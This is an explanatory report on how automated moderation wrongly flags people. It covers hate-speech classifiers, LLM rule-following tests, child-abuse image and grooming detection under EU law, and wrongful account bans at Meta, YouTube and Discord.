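A classifier for a language with few labelled posts has to rely on patterns from languages with many. This works for some plain insults, but slurs, jokes and polite forms of contempt often have no counterpart in other languages. Such classifiers are also harder to test. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the English tests to ten languages. Native speakers wrote the cases by hand, and *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023) puts the total at 36,582. But *Multilingual HateCheck* dropped the tests for reclaimed slurs, and for harmless words that look like slurs, because most of the languages had no direct equivalents. A high score on the suite therefore doesn't show how a classifier treats a community's own reclaimed words.

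Meta's claim to cover the languages of 98% of people online doesn't show how many innocent posts its software flags in each.

Bluesky's public labels are an indirect sign that text moderation depends more on English than image moderation does. In the data behind *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, 65–69% of the posts labelled as porn, sexual or nudity in 2025 were in English. For the labels "intolerant", "threat" and "rude", which mostly concern text and are usually applied by people, the share was 90–97%. Bluesky's moderators may notice or understand less abuse in other languages, but English speakers may also report each other more or argue more on Bluesky.

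### Images without their context

A photograph of a breast can be pornography, art or medical advice, and the caption often shows which. Bluesky sends images to Hive AI, a commercial classifier that returns scores for 128 visual categories. Software then labels an image if certain scores reach fixed thresholds, such as 0.96 for self-harm. Bluesky published these rules in 2024 and may have changed them since, but they reproduced 93% of its labels when researchers tested them on 336 labelled images. The scores come from the image, so a caption that explains it doesn't affect the label.

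To find out how often Bluesky's labels were wrong, the researchers drew 1,000 labelled posts, spread evenly over nine labels, and another 1,000 posts at random. Two members of the team judged each post as safe or unsafe under Bluesky's policies, and a third settled disagreements. The team agreed with 83.7% of the labels in the first set. Agreement was 100% for porn, 94% for nudity, 86% for sexual content without nudity and 80% for graphic media. It was lower for two labels that people apply, at 67% for "intolerant" and 51% for "rude".

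The 83.7% figure gives rare labels as much weight as common ones, so it doesn't reflect what users experience. Weighting each label by how often Bluesky applied it in 2025 raises the figure to about 95%, mainly because porn labels are so common and reliable. With the same weighting, about two thirds of the wrongly labelled posts would have the "sexual" label. These estimates are rough because they rest on about 111 posts per label. They also favour Bluesky, because the researchers counted a label as correct if the post was unsafe in any way, even if the label named the wrong harm.

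The second set had many more misses than false alarms. The team judged 27 of the 1,000 random posts unsafe, and Bluesky had labelled only six of them, all correctly.

The researchers looked more closely at 50 of the apparent false positives. Many were replies that they had judged without seeing the rest of the conversation. Bluesky's moderators may have seen it, so some of these labels were probably right. The others were ambiguous images, such as body art that resembled self-harm, film stills that looked like real gore, and pop album covers with no sexual intent. In a separate analysis, the team found a group of posts labeled as self-harm that showed an 1863 photograph of an enslaved man's scarred back. People had shared it to protest against the erasure of the history of slavery.

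Classifiers also misread drawings. Bluesky has a milder label for sexual themes in art, and according to its 2024 moderation report, moderators mostly applied it when users appealed because the software had misclassified figurative art. In 2025, this label typically appeared about 11 days after the post, when most followers would already have scrolled past.

In January 2021, the Oversight Board decided a case about a pink graphic on breast cancer symptoms, posted by an Instagram user in Brazil. The graphic included eight photographs, five of which showed uncovered nipples. Instagram's software removed it as adult nudity, even though the company's rules allowed nipples in posts that raise awareness of breast cancer. The software had failed to recognise the words "breast cancer", which appeared on the graphic in Portuguese. After the Board chose the case, the company restored the post and admitted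 a mistake. The Board still ruled on the case and asked for better detection of text on images. The consequences are far more serious when software mistakes a medical photograph of a child for CSAM.

### What language models changed

Because large language models take rules as text, a company can instruct a model to ignore quotations or allow medical images. Models that also process images can consider a photograph together with its caption. In practice, it is hard to get a model to apply the rule it is given rather than a more general standard of harm.

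Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026) tested this in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, using GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two smaller models. They gave each model the same texts under three separate rules. One rule prohibited explicit, severe or repeated offensive language but allowed mild or passing uses. Another prohibited texts whose author wanted or encouraged harm, and the third prohibited only practical instructions for causing harm.

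Under the rule about language, all four models flagged too much. The texts that at least one model wrongly flagged included "Life is a bitch but every dog has its day" and a complaint that a Fast and Furious film was "a load of shite". Under the rule about intent, the stronger models missed many violations. On a set of comments from news sites, Gemini found 25% of the violations and GPT-5.2 found 33%. The missed violations included comments that were hostile to immigrants but contained no threats.

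The models often failed when a rule about harmful intent and a rule about instructions required different answers. "How do I kill a person and get away with it?" suggests harmful intent but contains no instructions, so it breaks only the first rule. Llama, one of the smaller models, flagged it under both. It also flagged a question about which piracy websites to avoid. On a set of real chatbot conversations, the four models gave the correct pair of answers in only 6–17% of the cases where the two rules conflicted.

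The low scores may partly reflect errors in the answer key. Zhang and colleagues had another model, GPT-4.1, rate each text on six features, then used a fixed formula to turn the ratings into correct answers for each rule. Five people checked 200 examples, and their majority view matched the formula's answers 82% of the time for offensive language, 84% for intent and 98% for instructions. Given the last two figures, errors in the answer key are unlikely to explain most of the failures when the intent and instructions rules conflicted. OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models, which may follow written rules more closely.

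*The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) compares old and new tools more directly, using 4.3 million decisions to approve or remove content in 24 Reddit communities that publish their moderation logs. The logs cover about five years and end in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, so the bots in them are mostly simple programs, many of which search for keywords. One bot removed a comment containing "entrenched" because its filter for a banned topic matched the letters "tren". Another removed a joke in which a European called himself a "europoor", because the word was on a list of racist terms.

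Human moderators reversed many removals by bots. When moderators disputed a bot's initial decision, the bot had removed the comment 95% of the time. Bots' errors are less skewed toward removal than the logs suggest, because a bot that misses a bad comment usually leaves no record.

The researchers then gave six language models a community's name, description and rules along with a comment, and asked whether to approve or remove it. The score averages results for approvals and removals, and random guessing would get about 0.5. The best model, Llama 70B, scored 0.61 on undisputed human decisions, 0.59 on cases in which people had corrected a bot, and about 0.51 on cases in which human moderators had disagreed.

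A language model should have no trouble with "entrenched", and the model did handle the bots' mistakes almost as well as easy human decisions. But 0.61 is a poor score for easy cases. This may be partly because moderators sometimes remove a comment for reasons its text doesn't show, such as a new account or a decision to clear an entire thread. These results and those of Zhang's team suggest that language models fix many mistakes about words but still make mistakes about intent and about which rule applies. Those mistakes are harder for users to spot and challenge, because a model's misreading of a sarcastic comment may look like a judgment call, while anyone can see that "entrenched" is harmless.

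### When people disagree about the rule

Some of these apparent errors may be disagreements about what the rule means. If experienced moderators disagree about whether a comment is trolling, it makes little sense to call the software wrong for giving the same answer as one of them.

People disagree with each other about a substantial minority of cases. In the Reddit logs, 13.5% of decisions concerned content on which at least two moderators had taken opposite actions. Just over half of those, or about 7% of all decisions, involved only human moderators. Trolling accounted for about 10% of the disputed cases and 5% of the undisputed ones. In the test of written rules, pairs of human judges agreed only about 70% of the time on offensive language and on intent. Bluesky defines "rude" partly as disrespect "without constructive purpose", which may help explain why the researchers accepted only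 half of the "rude" labels.

Communities also differ in what they count as a mistake. Some political forums on Reddit used filters that removed any comment containing "idiot", including one from a user who was "scrolling comments like an idiot". Moderators there rarely reversed these removals, so this one was correct by the forum's own practice, even though a reasonable reader would call it silly.

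This argument doesn't excuse the clearest failures, though. Annotators agreed almost perfectly on the *HateCheck* texts, but Perspective flagged 96% of the ones that rejected hate. Instagram's rules allowed the breast-cancer post, and TikTok admitted its mistake about the fact-checker's video.

More innocent examples or a better model can correct a misreading, but a dispute needs a clearer rule or a more careful decision-maker. On Reddit, moderators who reversed a colleague's decision had on average 51 days more experience than the person they overruled. Alipour and colleagues suggest sending ambiguous cases to several moderators or to the most experienced ones. A classifier scores these cases like any others, and two equally accurate classifiers may decide them differently.

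## How child-abuse detection accuses innocent people

Someone mistakenly flagged for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) can lose their account immediately and have their name passed to the police, while a mistaken hate-speech flag usually only leads to a post being removed. American law requires online services to report any apparent CSAM they learn of to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit that passes reports to police around the world. The law doesn't require companies to search for the material, but many do, because failing to detect it can leave a child with an abuser.

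Outsiders can hardly check the results of child-abuse detection, because possessing images of child abuse is a crime in most countries. An accused user can't safely show the flagged picture to a journalist, and academics can't build a test set as they did for hate speech. Most of what we know about the errors comes from companies, police forces and the people they accused.

### Matching known files

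Services find most known abuse material by hash matching. Meta's open-source tool PDQ, for example, reduces a picture to a 256-bit hash. The hashes of two unrelated pictures differ in about 128 bits on average, and Meta's documentation suggests treating two pictures as a match if they differ in 31 or fewer. If the bits were random, unrelated pictures would practically never match, but pictures with little detail can have hashes similar enough to match.

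The most widely used tool is Microsoft's PhotoDNA. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025), a review of message scanning in the EU, gives PhotoDNA's false-positive rate as no more than 1 in 50 billion. This estimate comes from 2019 testimony to the US Congress by Hany Farid, a computer scientist who helped develop the tool.

In 2023, Google's reviewers did not confirm 18 of the 1,576 files that hash matching had flagged on its EU messaging services, or 1 in 88. In 2024, they did not confirm 10 of 1,834. These figures and Farid's estimate of 1 in 50 billion could both be right, because Google's are shares of flagged files and his is a share of all files scanned. But at his rate, it would take 900 billion scanned files to produce 18 chance matches. Google uses several matching tools and hasn't published how many files it scanned.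 More likely, many of the 18 were correct matches to files that the reviewers didn't think belonged on the list.

Wrong entries seem to be rare on the best-kept lists. NCMEC says outside auditors confirmed that 99.99% of the entries on its list were CSAM under American law. Other lists may be less reliable, and police can make the same kind of mistake. *BKA meldet Kinderpornografie, die keine ist* (Meister, 2026) reports that the German federal police, the BKA, accused a hosting company of distributing child pornography over two legal YouTube videos. One was apparently a documentary about the composer Hans Zimmer. The police had evidently not looked at the videos, and they admitted the error only after journalists asked.

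One safeguard is to wait for several matches to known abuse images before acting. In 2021 Apple planned to scan photographs being uploaded to iCloud and to alert a human reviewer only after about 30 matches in one account. Apple said this would keep the chance of wrongly flagging an account below one in a trillion per year. Within weeks, researchers had produced unrelated pictures to which Apple's system gave the same fingerprint, and the company later dropped the plan. Waiting for 30 matches protects people well against accidental matches, which are mostly independent of each other, but it does little for someone whose account an intruder has filled with real abuse images.

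### New images and family photographs

Hash matching can only find images already on a list, so some services also use classifiers to look for new material. These learn to recognise features such as nudity and a youthful appearance, which also appear in bath-time snapshots, pictures of a rash and photographs of young-looking adults.

Thorn, an American child-protection nonprofit, says its classifier can reach 99% precision. The Commission's review equates this with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, but both figures can be true only if roughly a tenth of the scanned files are CSAM. Microsoft identified CSAM in about one of every 370,000 items it scanned in 2024. At that base rate, a 0.1% false-positive rate would mean about 370 false flags for every correct one. A service that scans ordinary messages therefore needs a far stricter threshold, or must use the classifier only on files that are already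 suspicious for another reason.

Kashmir Hill reported the best-known mistake of this kind in the New York Times in August 2022, identifying the father involved only as Mark. In February 2021, Mark noticed that his toddler son's penis was swollen. A nurse asked the family to send photographs before a video consultation, and Mark's wife took some with his phone. Mark's hand was visible in one of them. The doctor prescribed antibiotics and the boy recovered.

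Mark's phone had automatically copied the photographs to Google's cloud. Two days after they were taken, Google disabled his account for "harmful content" that might be illegal. He lost his email, contacts and years of family photographs. He also lost his phone number, because Google was his mobile provider. He appealed and explained the medical reason for the photographs, but Google rejected the appeal within days without saying why.

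Google had also reported Mark. A San Francisco police investigator obtained a warrant for everything in his account, including searches, location history and messages, and concluded that no crime had occurred. The investigator had tried to contact Mark, but Mark's phone number and email address no longer worked. Mark learned of the investigation only in December 2021, when the police sent him a letter. He appealed to Google again with the police report, but the company still refused to restore his account.

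Google told the newspaper that it stood by its decision. It said its reviewers had seen no rash or redness in the photographs and had also flagged an older video of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. Mark could not remember the video and no longer had access to it, but he thought it might have been a private family moment. Hill found a second father, in Texas, who had lost his account over pictures for a paediatrician. The police had cleared him too. In November 2023 she reported that Google had changed its appeals process for such cases, and that an Australian mother had recovered her account after losing it over a video of her naked young son.

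A human reviewer agreed with the software in Mark's case, but a reviewer who sees only the picture doesn't know about the nurse's request. Google's published error ratio counts a detection as wrong only if a reviewer rejected it, so a photograph like Mark's would have counted as a correct detection if a hash tool had flagged it. In the EU in 2024, Google counted 10 wrong matches but restored 19 accounts after appeals. The Commission notes that companies don't give their reasons for reinstating accounts, so some of the 19 may have been restored for reasons other than a wrongly judged picture.

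### Conversations that look like grooming

Other classifiers look for grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online to abuse them. The software rates a conversation on several characteristics and combines the ratings into one probability. Moderators then review the conversations that score highest.

The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) allows detection software to detect patterns that point to abuse, but the software must not be able to deduce the substance of a conversation. It has to rely on objective risk factors, such as an age difference and the likely involvement of a child. This protects privacy, but it also prevents the software from using much of the information that would clear an innocent person. A swimming coach who arranges to drive a 13-year-old home, or an uncle who asks his niece to keep a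 birthday surprise secret, matches part of the pattern.

Yubo, a social app popular with teenagers, reported that its moderators took no action on 20% of the cases its software flagged as grooming in 2023, and on 13% in 2024. A wrong flag does little harm if a moderator catches it. Yubo suspended 6,780 EU accounts in 2023 for soliciting or sexually exploiting a child. Across all its child-safety suspensions in the EU that year, 1,159 users complained and about 50 got their accounts back.

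Text detection may soon matter more than image detection. NCMEC's grooming reports concerning the EU rose from 7,691 in 2022 to 106,069 in 2024. The Commission's review doesn't show how many were correct.

Under the EU regulation, a person must confirm a new image or a suspected case of grooming before the company reports it, but the company can report a match with a known file without this check. The exception makes sense if the only risk is a chance match, but it gives someone whose harmless file was listed by mistake less protection than Mark had.

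### What the companies count as errors

Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo reported to the Commission on their scanning of messages in the EU. Three of them gave error ratios based on more than a handful of cases, and each ratio measures something different.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1.14% | 0.54% | Share of hash matches that reviewers did not confirm |
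| Meta | 0.32% | 0.12% | Share of all items acted on that Meta restored after an appeal |
| Yubo | 20% | 13% | Share of cases flagged as grooming in which moderators took no action |

Meta has the lowest figure because it counts only mistakes that a user appealed and Meta then admitted. In 2024 it acted on about 1.5 million items and restored 1,800. Users had appealed about 76,900 of these actions, so 2.3% of appeals succeeded, down from 4.6% in 2023. If Meta's reviewers wrongly reject an appeal, the mistake isn't counted, which lowers the published error ratio. A low success rate doesn't prove that the reviews were poor, since people who really shared abuse images also have good reason to appeal. But a company can't measure its errors by counting successful appeals, because its reviewers may repeat the original mistakes.

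### The Instagram and Facebook bans

In about May 2025, people on Reddit and other forums began to complain that Meta had disabled their accounts for child sexual exploitation although they had posted nothing of the kind. In July, BBC News described three men whom Instagram had accused of breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation. Meta restored their accounts after the BBC raised the cases with its press office. One of the men, from Aberdeen, had lost more than ten years of messages and photographs, and said the accusation had given him sleepless nights.

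By then, over 100 people had told the BBC that Meta had wrongly banned them, though not all for child exploitation, and over 27,000 had signed a petition about Meta's bans and appeals. Meta declined to comment on the three men's cases but said that it acts on accounts that break its rules and that people can appeal. It had admitted a technical error affecting Facebook Groups but denied that wrongful bans had increased more widely.

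A year later, the petition had more than 60,000 signatures, according to The Next Web's *Meta's AI is deleting accounts* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation. The investigation included Athenia Rodney, who has run a group called JuneteenthNY for 17 years. Meta deleted her accounts over alleged child exploitation material. Hackers had taken over the accounts, so the software may have correctly flagged the material but attributed it to the wrong person. Rodney sent identity documents, complained to the Federal Trade Commission and messaged Meta employees on LinkedIn, but made no progress until the newspaper intervened. Meta said its older tools, not its new AI systems, had banned all five accounts the Times asked about.

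Nobody outside Meta knows how many people it has wrongly accused. Anyone can sign the petition, and it covers bans of every kind, so the number of signatures doesn't show how many people were wrongly accused. The confirmed cases are the few bans that Meta reversed after journalists contacted its press office. They prove that the mistakes happen and that ordinary appeals didn't catch them, but they can't be used to estimate how often the mistakes happen.

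Meta says it automatically removed over four million suspicious accounts worldwide in the previous year, according to *Meta Removes Violating Ads, Disables Accounts After Child Abuse Reports* (2026), a story by the Indian news agency ANI. Even if 99% of those removals were correct, Meta would have removed over 40,000 accounts by mistake.

At the end of October 2026, *Metas Willkür unterworfen* (Stroebele Romero, 2026) reported that Meta was still disabling the accounts of people and organisations without a clear explanation. Meta has not published how many people it wrongly banned for child exploitation or how many of them it has reinstated.

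### What the police find in the reports

Police figures provide a check that doesn't depend on the companies, and Germany's are the largest. In 2024 the BKA received 205,728 reports from NCMEC, of which 106,353, or 52%, were relevant under German criminal law, according to a joint government press release (BMI, BKA and UBSKM, 2025). For 2023, a parliamentary paper puts the number of relevant reports at 89,336 (Bundestag, 2025), just under half of the 180,287 Germany received.

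Irish figures are older and less favourable. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a rights group, obtained them from the police in 2022. Of 4,192 NCMEC reports in 2020, 852 (20%) contained abuse material and 471 (11%) were false positives. Opponents of scanning often quote a Swiss federal police estimate, also several years old, that about 80% of reports had no criminal relevance.

It would be wrong to conclude that the software is mistaken in half of German cases or four fifths of Swiss ones. A report can fail to lead to a prosecution for several reasons, and only some of them are detection errors:

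- The file isn't abuse material at all. It may show a child on a beach, or an adult who looks young.
- The file shows what the software detected, but no crime took place. Mark's photographs belong here, and so do pictures that two 16-year-olds exchange willingly in a country that allows it.
- The content is illegal in the United States, where NCMEC works, but legal where the user lives.
- A crime took place, but the police can't identify the user, or already have a report about the same person.

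The Irish count of 471 comes closest to measuring the first of these. Germany's 48% includes at least the first three. Sweden told the Commission that not all the reports it receives describe crimes under Swedish law, and that several can concern the same user. Danish police opened 2,097 cases in 2024 after receiving 10,918 reports, but the remaining reports, roughly 8,800, were not necessarily false.

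These distinctions may matter little to the person reported. Someone whose report is accurate but describes no crime can still lose their account and may face a search warrant, just as an offender would. The companies apply their own rules, and as Mark found, a police finding of innocence doesn't oblige them to reverse their decisions.

The Commission's 2025 review couldn't settle the question for the EU as a whole. Only Belgium reported how many reports were suitable for investigation, having changed its method for 2024 to count only those. Portugal sent no count of reports, and many other countries sent partial ones. The Commission's first review, in 2023, had much the same problems.

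### The children found through these reports

Child-protection groups and police answer that a report is a lead, and that nobody expects every lead to end in a conviction. When the EU's scanning rules were about to lapse in March 2026, Catherine De Bolle, head of the European police agency Europol, said she was gravely concerned and stressed how important the material is to investigations, according to Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations*. The German parliamentary paper also attributes a considerable share of the cases police solve to NCMEC's reports.

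The Commission concludes that voluntary reporting has helped to identify a significant number of victims. Its tables add up to 22,473 children identified in 2024, but this total doesn't show how many were found through scanning. Germany accounts for 19,344 of them, including children whose cases had nothing to do with the internet. The other countries identified 3,129, some of them through sources other than scanning. Finland reported 1,045, Italy 500 and Sweden 118.

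Austria counts only children it identified through NCMEC reports. It found 6 in 2022, 13 in 2023 and 6 in 2024. It received over 18,000 reports in 2024, so it identified about one child for every 3,000 reports that year. This ratio leaves out some benefits. A report from Austria may help identify a child in another country, and a known image may show someone the police rescued years ago. Taking that image down doesn't add to the count, but it spares the person from having strangers keep sharing pictures of their abuse. The Commission argues that judging scanning by the number of children rescued would be inappropriate, given what abuse does to each child.

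The Commission says that the data are insufficient to determine definitively whether scanning is proportionate, but also that there are "no indications" that it is disproportionate. Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against scanning, calls this an argument from ignorance in *Chat control evaluation report*. His criticism of the logic is fair, since missing data can't count in favour of either side. But there is good evidence that scanning has led police to some children who were being abused. Nobody has shown how many of these children the police would have found by searching only suspects' messages, or how many innocent people came under investigation because of scanning.

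### The EU rules in late 2026

EU law protects the confidentiality of private messages, so companies need an exception to scan them. A temporary exception from 2021 expired on 3 April 2026 because the Parliament and the member states could not agree to extend it.

The lapse of the exception was an imperfect test of how much depends on it. The BKA was still receiving over 10,000 reports a month in June, and *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch* (Meister, 2026) concluded that the lapse had changed nothing. But the exception covers only messaging and email, which supplied 36% of NCMEC's reports concerning the EU in 2024, down from 68% in 2022 as services adopted end-to-end encryption, which prevents them from reading messages. Some companies also seem to have kept scanning without the exception. A nearly forgotten German lawsuit against the practice could now succeed, according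 to *Streit um Chatkontrolle* (Rath, 2026).

Parliament rejected the exception in March but revived it on 9 July through a rarely used procedure (Stan, *EU Parliament revives child-abuse scanning bill*, 2026). The Council, which represents the member states, gave final approval on 23 July (CADE Project, *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection*, 2026). The new regulation runs until 3 April 2028. It allows but doesn't require companies to scan for known and new abuse images and for grooming, and it excludes audio and end-to-end encrypted messages.

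The regulation also contains duties that would have helped Mark. Companies must limit false positives as far as possible and correct the consequences of mistakes without delay. When they remove content or block an account, they must tell the user how to complain to the company, and that the user can also complain to a data protection authority or go to court. They must also publish error figures for each technology they use. The previous regulation had a similar requirement, which no company met because all of them reported combined figures.

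Negotiations on permanent rules have stalled over which messages companies may scan. At least nine governments want to let companies look for known images, new images and grooming, according to a German diplomatic cable summarised in *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026). The Parliament wants searches to cover only known images, target specific users and be approved in advance. Its position would rule out searching for new images and grooming, the two methods most likely to wrongly flag innocent people but also the two that can find abuse not yet on a list.

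Negotiators had provisionally agreed to exclude encrypted messages. Then a leak on 1 December showed that the Irish presidency of the Council had proposed removing the explicit protection for these messages from the rules on voluntary scanning, according to *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026). The German Bar Association warned that this could allow companies to scan messages on people's phones before encryption. Nearly 600 security and privacy researchers signed an open letter against untargeted scanning, according to *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026). As of early December, the negotiators planned to conclude the talks on 8 December but had not agreed on the main points. If the talks fail, the temporary rules stay in force until April 2028.

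## How whole accounts are wrongly flagged and disabled

Losing an account usually does more harm than losing a post, because the user also loses messages, contacts, an audience and sometimes a business. When the Oversight Board (2026) took up the case of a permanently disabled Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers, it received over 750 public comments. People who had lost their accounts had been complaining to the Board since it began taking cases in 2020. The case also illustrated online abuse of women in public life and its connection to physical violence, the kind of harm that bans are meant to stop.

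A service may disable an account because it has received too many strikes for its posts. It may also disable one because of how the account behaves or which other accounts it seems connected to, even if every post is harmless.

### Judging behaviour

Spammers and fraudsters can post innocent-looking material, so services also look at how someone runs an account. Few people follow 500 strangers in ten minutes or post at exactly equal intervals all night. A service can record the device and internet address behind each login, then compare them with the account's history and with other accounts. If forty new accounts share one phone and one payment card, the same person probably runs them all.

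On its own, each of these signals often has an innocent explanation. Families share tablets, students in a hall of residence share an internet address, and a marketing agency may run thirty clients' accounts from one office. Software therefore combines several signals. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta AI product marketed as boosting support and safety* quotes Meta's March 2026 description of a system for spotting hijacked accounts. The system looks for a login from a new place, a changed password and edits to the profile, which "in isolation, look harmless" to a human reviewer.

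Combining signals can make a detector seem more reliable than it is. Suppose a detector flags anyone who logs in from a new place, changes their password and edits their profile in the same week. In any week, 5% of genuine users do the first, 1% the second and 4% the third. If these events were unrelated, all three would coincide for one user in 50,000, or 20 in a million. But someone who loses a phone on holiday may well do all three in two days. If just one genuine user in 1,000 has a week like that, the detector will flag about 1,000 in a million, 50 times as many as if the events were unrelated.

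A false alarm of this kind is a nuisance if the service asks the owner to confirm their identity, but far worse if it disables the account. The owner may also have no offending post to defend.

### How false strikes add up

Strike systems require repeated violations before disabling an account, which should protect people from occasional mistakes. YouTube says a first violation normally brings only a warning and the next one a strike. How much this protects people depends on whether the mistakes are independent of each other.

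Recall the user who writes 1,000 innocent posts a year at a 0.1% error rate. If each error brings a strike, the 63% chance of at least one comes from this formula:

1 − (1 − 0.001)^1000 ≈ 0.63

Now suppose the service disables an account after five strikes in a year. If the errors are independent, the number of false strikes, k, approximately follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counting rare events. Its average, m, is the number of posts times the error rate, which here is 1:

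P(k) = e^(−m) × m^k / k!

Subtracting the chances of zero to four strikes from 1 gives the chance of five or more:

1 − e^(−1) × (1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/24) ≈ 0.0037

About 0.37% of these users would lose their accounts. Among ten million such users, that is about 37,000 people who broke no rule. If reviewers corrected nine in ten false strikes on appeal, the average would drop to 0.1 false strikes per user, and only about one user in ten million would reach five.

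Real errors cluster among the same users, because a classifier that misclassifies someone's dialect or holiday photographs once will probably do it again. In the table, the average stays at one false strike per user per year, and only the distribution of strikes changes.

| How the false strikes fall | Users who lose their account | Number in ten million |
|---|---|---|
| Independently, at the same rate for everyone | 0.37% | 37,000 |
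| Half of them on a tenth of the users | 5.6% | 560,000 |
| On whole sets of five similar posts at once | 18% | 1.8 million |

In the second row, the unlucky tenth get an average of five false strikes each, and 56% of them lose their accounts. Under the third row's assumptions, people post in sets of five similar pictures and the classifier misreads either all or none of a set. One misread set therefore produces all five strikes needed to disable an account. Letting strikes expire helps when mistakes are spread over a year, but not when five occur in one afternoon. Reviewers' errors can cluster in the same way, because a reviewer who makes the same mistake as the classifier will uphold every strike.

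Given this arithmetic, a simple safeguard would be to count several similar posts flagged on the same day as one strike. This would help a determined offender slightly, but it would do much more for an innocent person whose album of photographs was misclassified.

### Links to other accounts

A fraudster who loses one account will usually open another, so services also penalise accounts that seem to have the same owner. YouTube doesn't let the owner of a terminated channel use, possess or create any other. The ban extends to channels that feature the person repeatedly or prominently, and YouTube uses software and people to find them, according to PPC Land's *YouTube addresses creator concerns on content moderation and appeals*. If YouTube links the wrong people, one of them can lose a channel because of a stranger's violations.

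Enderman, a technology YouTuber with more than 350,000 subscribers, said YouTube wrongly terminated their main channel in November 2025. YouTube had first terminated Enderman's second channel, citing a link to a Japanese channel with three copyright strikes, to which Enderman had no apparent connection. It terminated the main channel on 3 November, according to Sportskeeda's *Why was Enderman’s YouTube channel removed?*, and later reinstated it, as SlashGear's *A Popular Tech YouTuber Was Banned* reports. The owner of another channel, Scrachit Gaming, reported the same false link.

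Enderman blamed AI. SlashGear points out that it isn't clear how YouTube decides that channels are connected. YouTube says it uses automation only when its systems are highly confident that content breaks a rule, but this doesn't show how much evidence the company needs before it links two owners.

Another creator lost a channel with over 100,000 subscribers because of a comment they had written from a different account at age 13. Search Engine Journal reports that YouTube eventually told the creator the ban "was a mistake on our end".

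After a week of such complaints, YouTube staff reviewed hundreds of social media posts and the channels involved. On 13 November the company announced that it had upheld the vast majority of the terminations, overturned a handful and found no bugs. The upheld cases included channels that mass-uploaded auto-generated videos or copied other people's work with minimal edits. The review is a reason not to treat every complaint as a wrongful ban, since spammers complain too. It is weaker evidence that YouTube rarely makes mistakes, because the company was checking its own decisions and gave no exact counts.

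YouTube had terminated over 12 million channels in 2025 by 11 December, and 20.5 million in the last quarter of 2023 alone, but these totals don't show how many terminations were mistakes. In a post quoted by longform.social, its support team explained that channels are not the same as creators, because one scam account can have hundreds of channels. This also means that a low error rate per channel can hide a high one per person. If YouTube terminated a scammer with 300 channels and three innocent people with one channel each, 99% of the terminations would be correct even though three of the four owners were innocent.

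An owner whose channel was wrongly terminated may understandably open another to tell subscribers what happened, but doing so is a real violation of the rule against new channels. In October 2025 YouTube began a pilot that lets some terminated creators request a new channel, after acknowledging that lifetime terminations can be difficult for them. They must wait a year and start with no subscribers.

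### Losing several services at once

An error can also spread between services owned by the same company. In May 2026, Fran Soza Martínez, a Nicaraguan journalist in Berlin, found that he had lost two Instagram accounts, one for a podcast on queer and migrant subjects and the other for a business that rents equipment to queer and trans artists. Stroebele Romero reports that he lost them because Meta had taken down the Facebook account to which both were linked. Meta alleged a violation on that account, but its email gave no specific reason.

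A journalist who lost access to Instagram and Threads at the same time could not tell which account contained the supposed violation, according to the Spokesman-Recorder's *When Meta Deletes You*. In Europe, Meta's bans can extend to WhatsApp, which many people use for work and childcare. The Next Web reports that the technology writer M.G. Siegler, whom Meta has banned three times, lost access to WhatsApp without warning or explanation. Mark, the father whom Google wrongly accused over medical photographs, similarly lost his phone number.

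Shared penalties make sense against fraud, since a scammer banned from Facebook could otherwise continue on Instagram. But a false positive does more harm with each service the person loses, so evidence that justifies closing one account may be too weak to justify closing four. A company should therefore require more certainty before it applies a ban everywhere.

### A bug that kept cleared users banned

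Discord, a chat service with more than 200 million monthly users, uses software to flag uploads that resemble known harmful material. Because the company expects the software to make mistakes, a member of staff reviews each match, and the system should only pause the user's uploads in the meantime. Between May and early July 2026, a bug caused it to ban the account instead. Staff reviewed the flagged images and cleared the users, but the same bug stopped the system from lifting the bans. Discord explained this in a statement that donn reposted in *Discord bans (then unbans) around 8400 accounts*.

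A bug at Discord led to bans over benign images, affecting about 8,200 accounts from May onwards and another 200 over the first weekend of July. *Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for Benign Images* (Dellinger, 2026) attributes the bans to pictures of grids, such as chessboards and Minecraft inventories. One user reported a permanent suspension for alleged CSAM after posting a Minecraft screenshot. But according to GMX, Discord's chief technology officer, Stanislav Vishnevskiy, linked only about 200 bans to grids and the rest to "other benign images".

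Someone banned in May could have waited about two months for a correction. Discord says it has unbanned everyone affected, though users dispute this in a community note on its post, according to Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug*.

The human reviewers had made the right decision, but it had no effect, so any accuracy figure based on their decisions would have looked fine throughout. The bans affected only about 0.004% of Discord's users, too few to stand out in an overall error rate. Checking each day whether any users that staff had cleared were still banned would probably have exposed the bug in May.

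### The No Kings account

No Kings is an American coalition that organises protests against President Trump. Instagram took its account offline at about 1:30 p.m. Eastern time on Saturday 17 October 2026, while the coalition was holding thousands of events to encourage early voting in the midterm elections. The account reappeared after roughly 90 minutes, but the organisers couldn't post until after 5 p.m., according to *Meta shuts down "No Kings" account during major anti-Trump protest* (Legum, 2026).

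Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, gave two different explanations. Just after 6 p.m. that day, he wrote that accounts that post, share or comment "at very high frequencies" can trigger automated systems, and that this had happened to No Kings. The organisers replied that they had posted only a handful of times in the previous 24 hours, along with a livestream.

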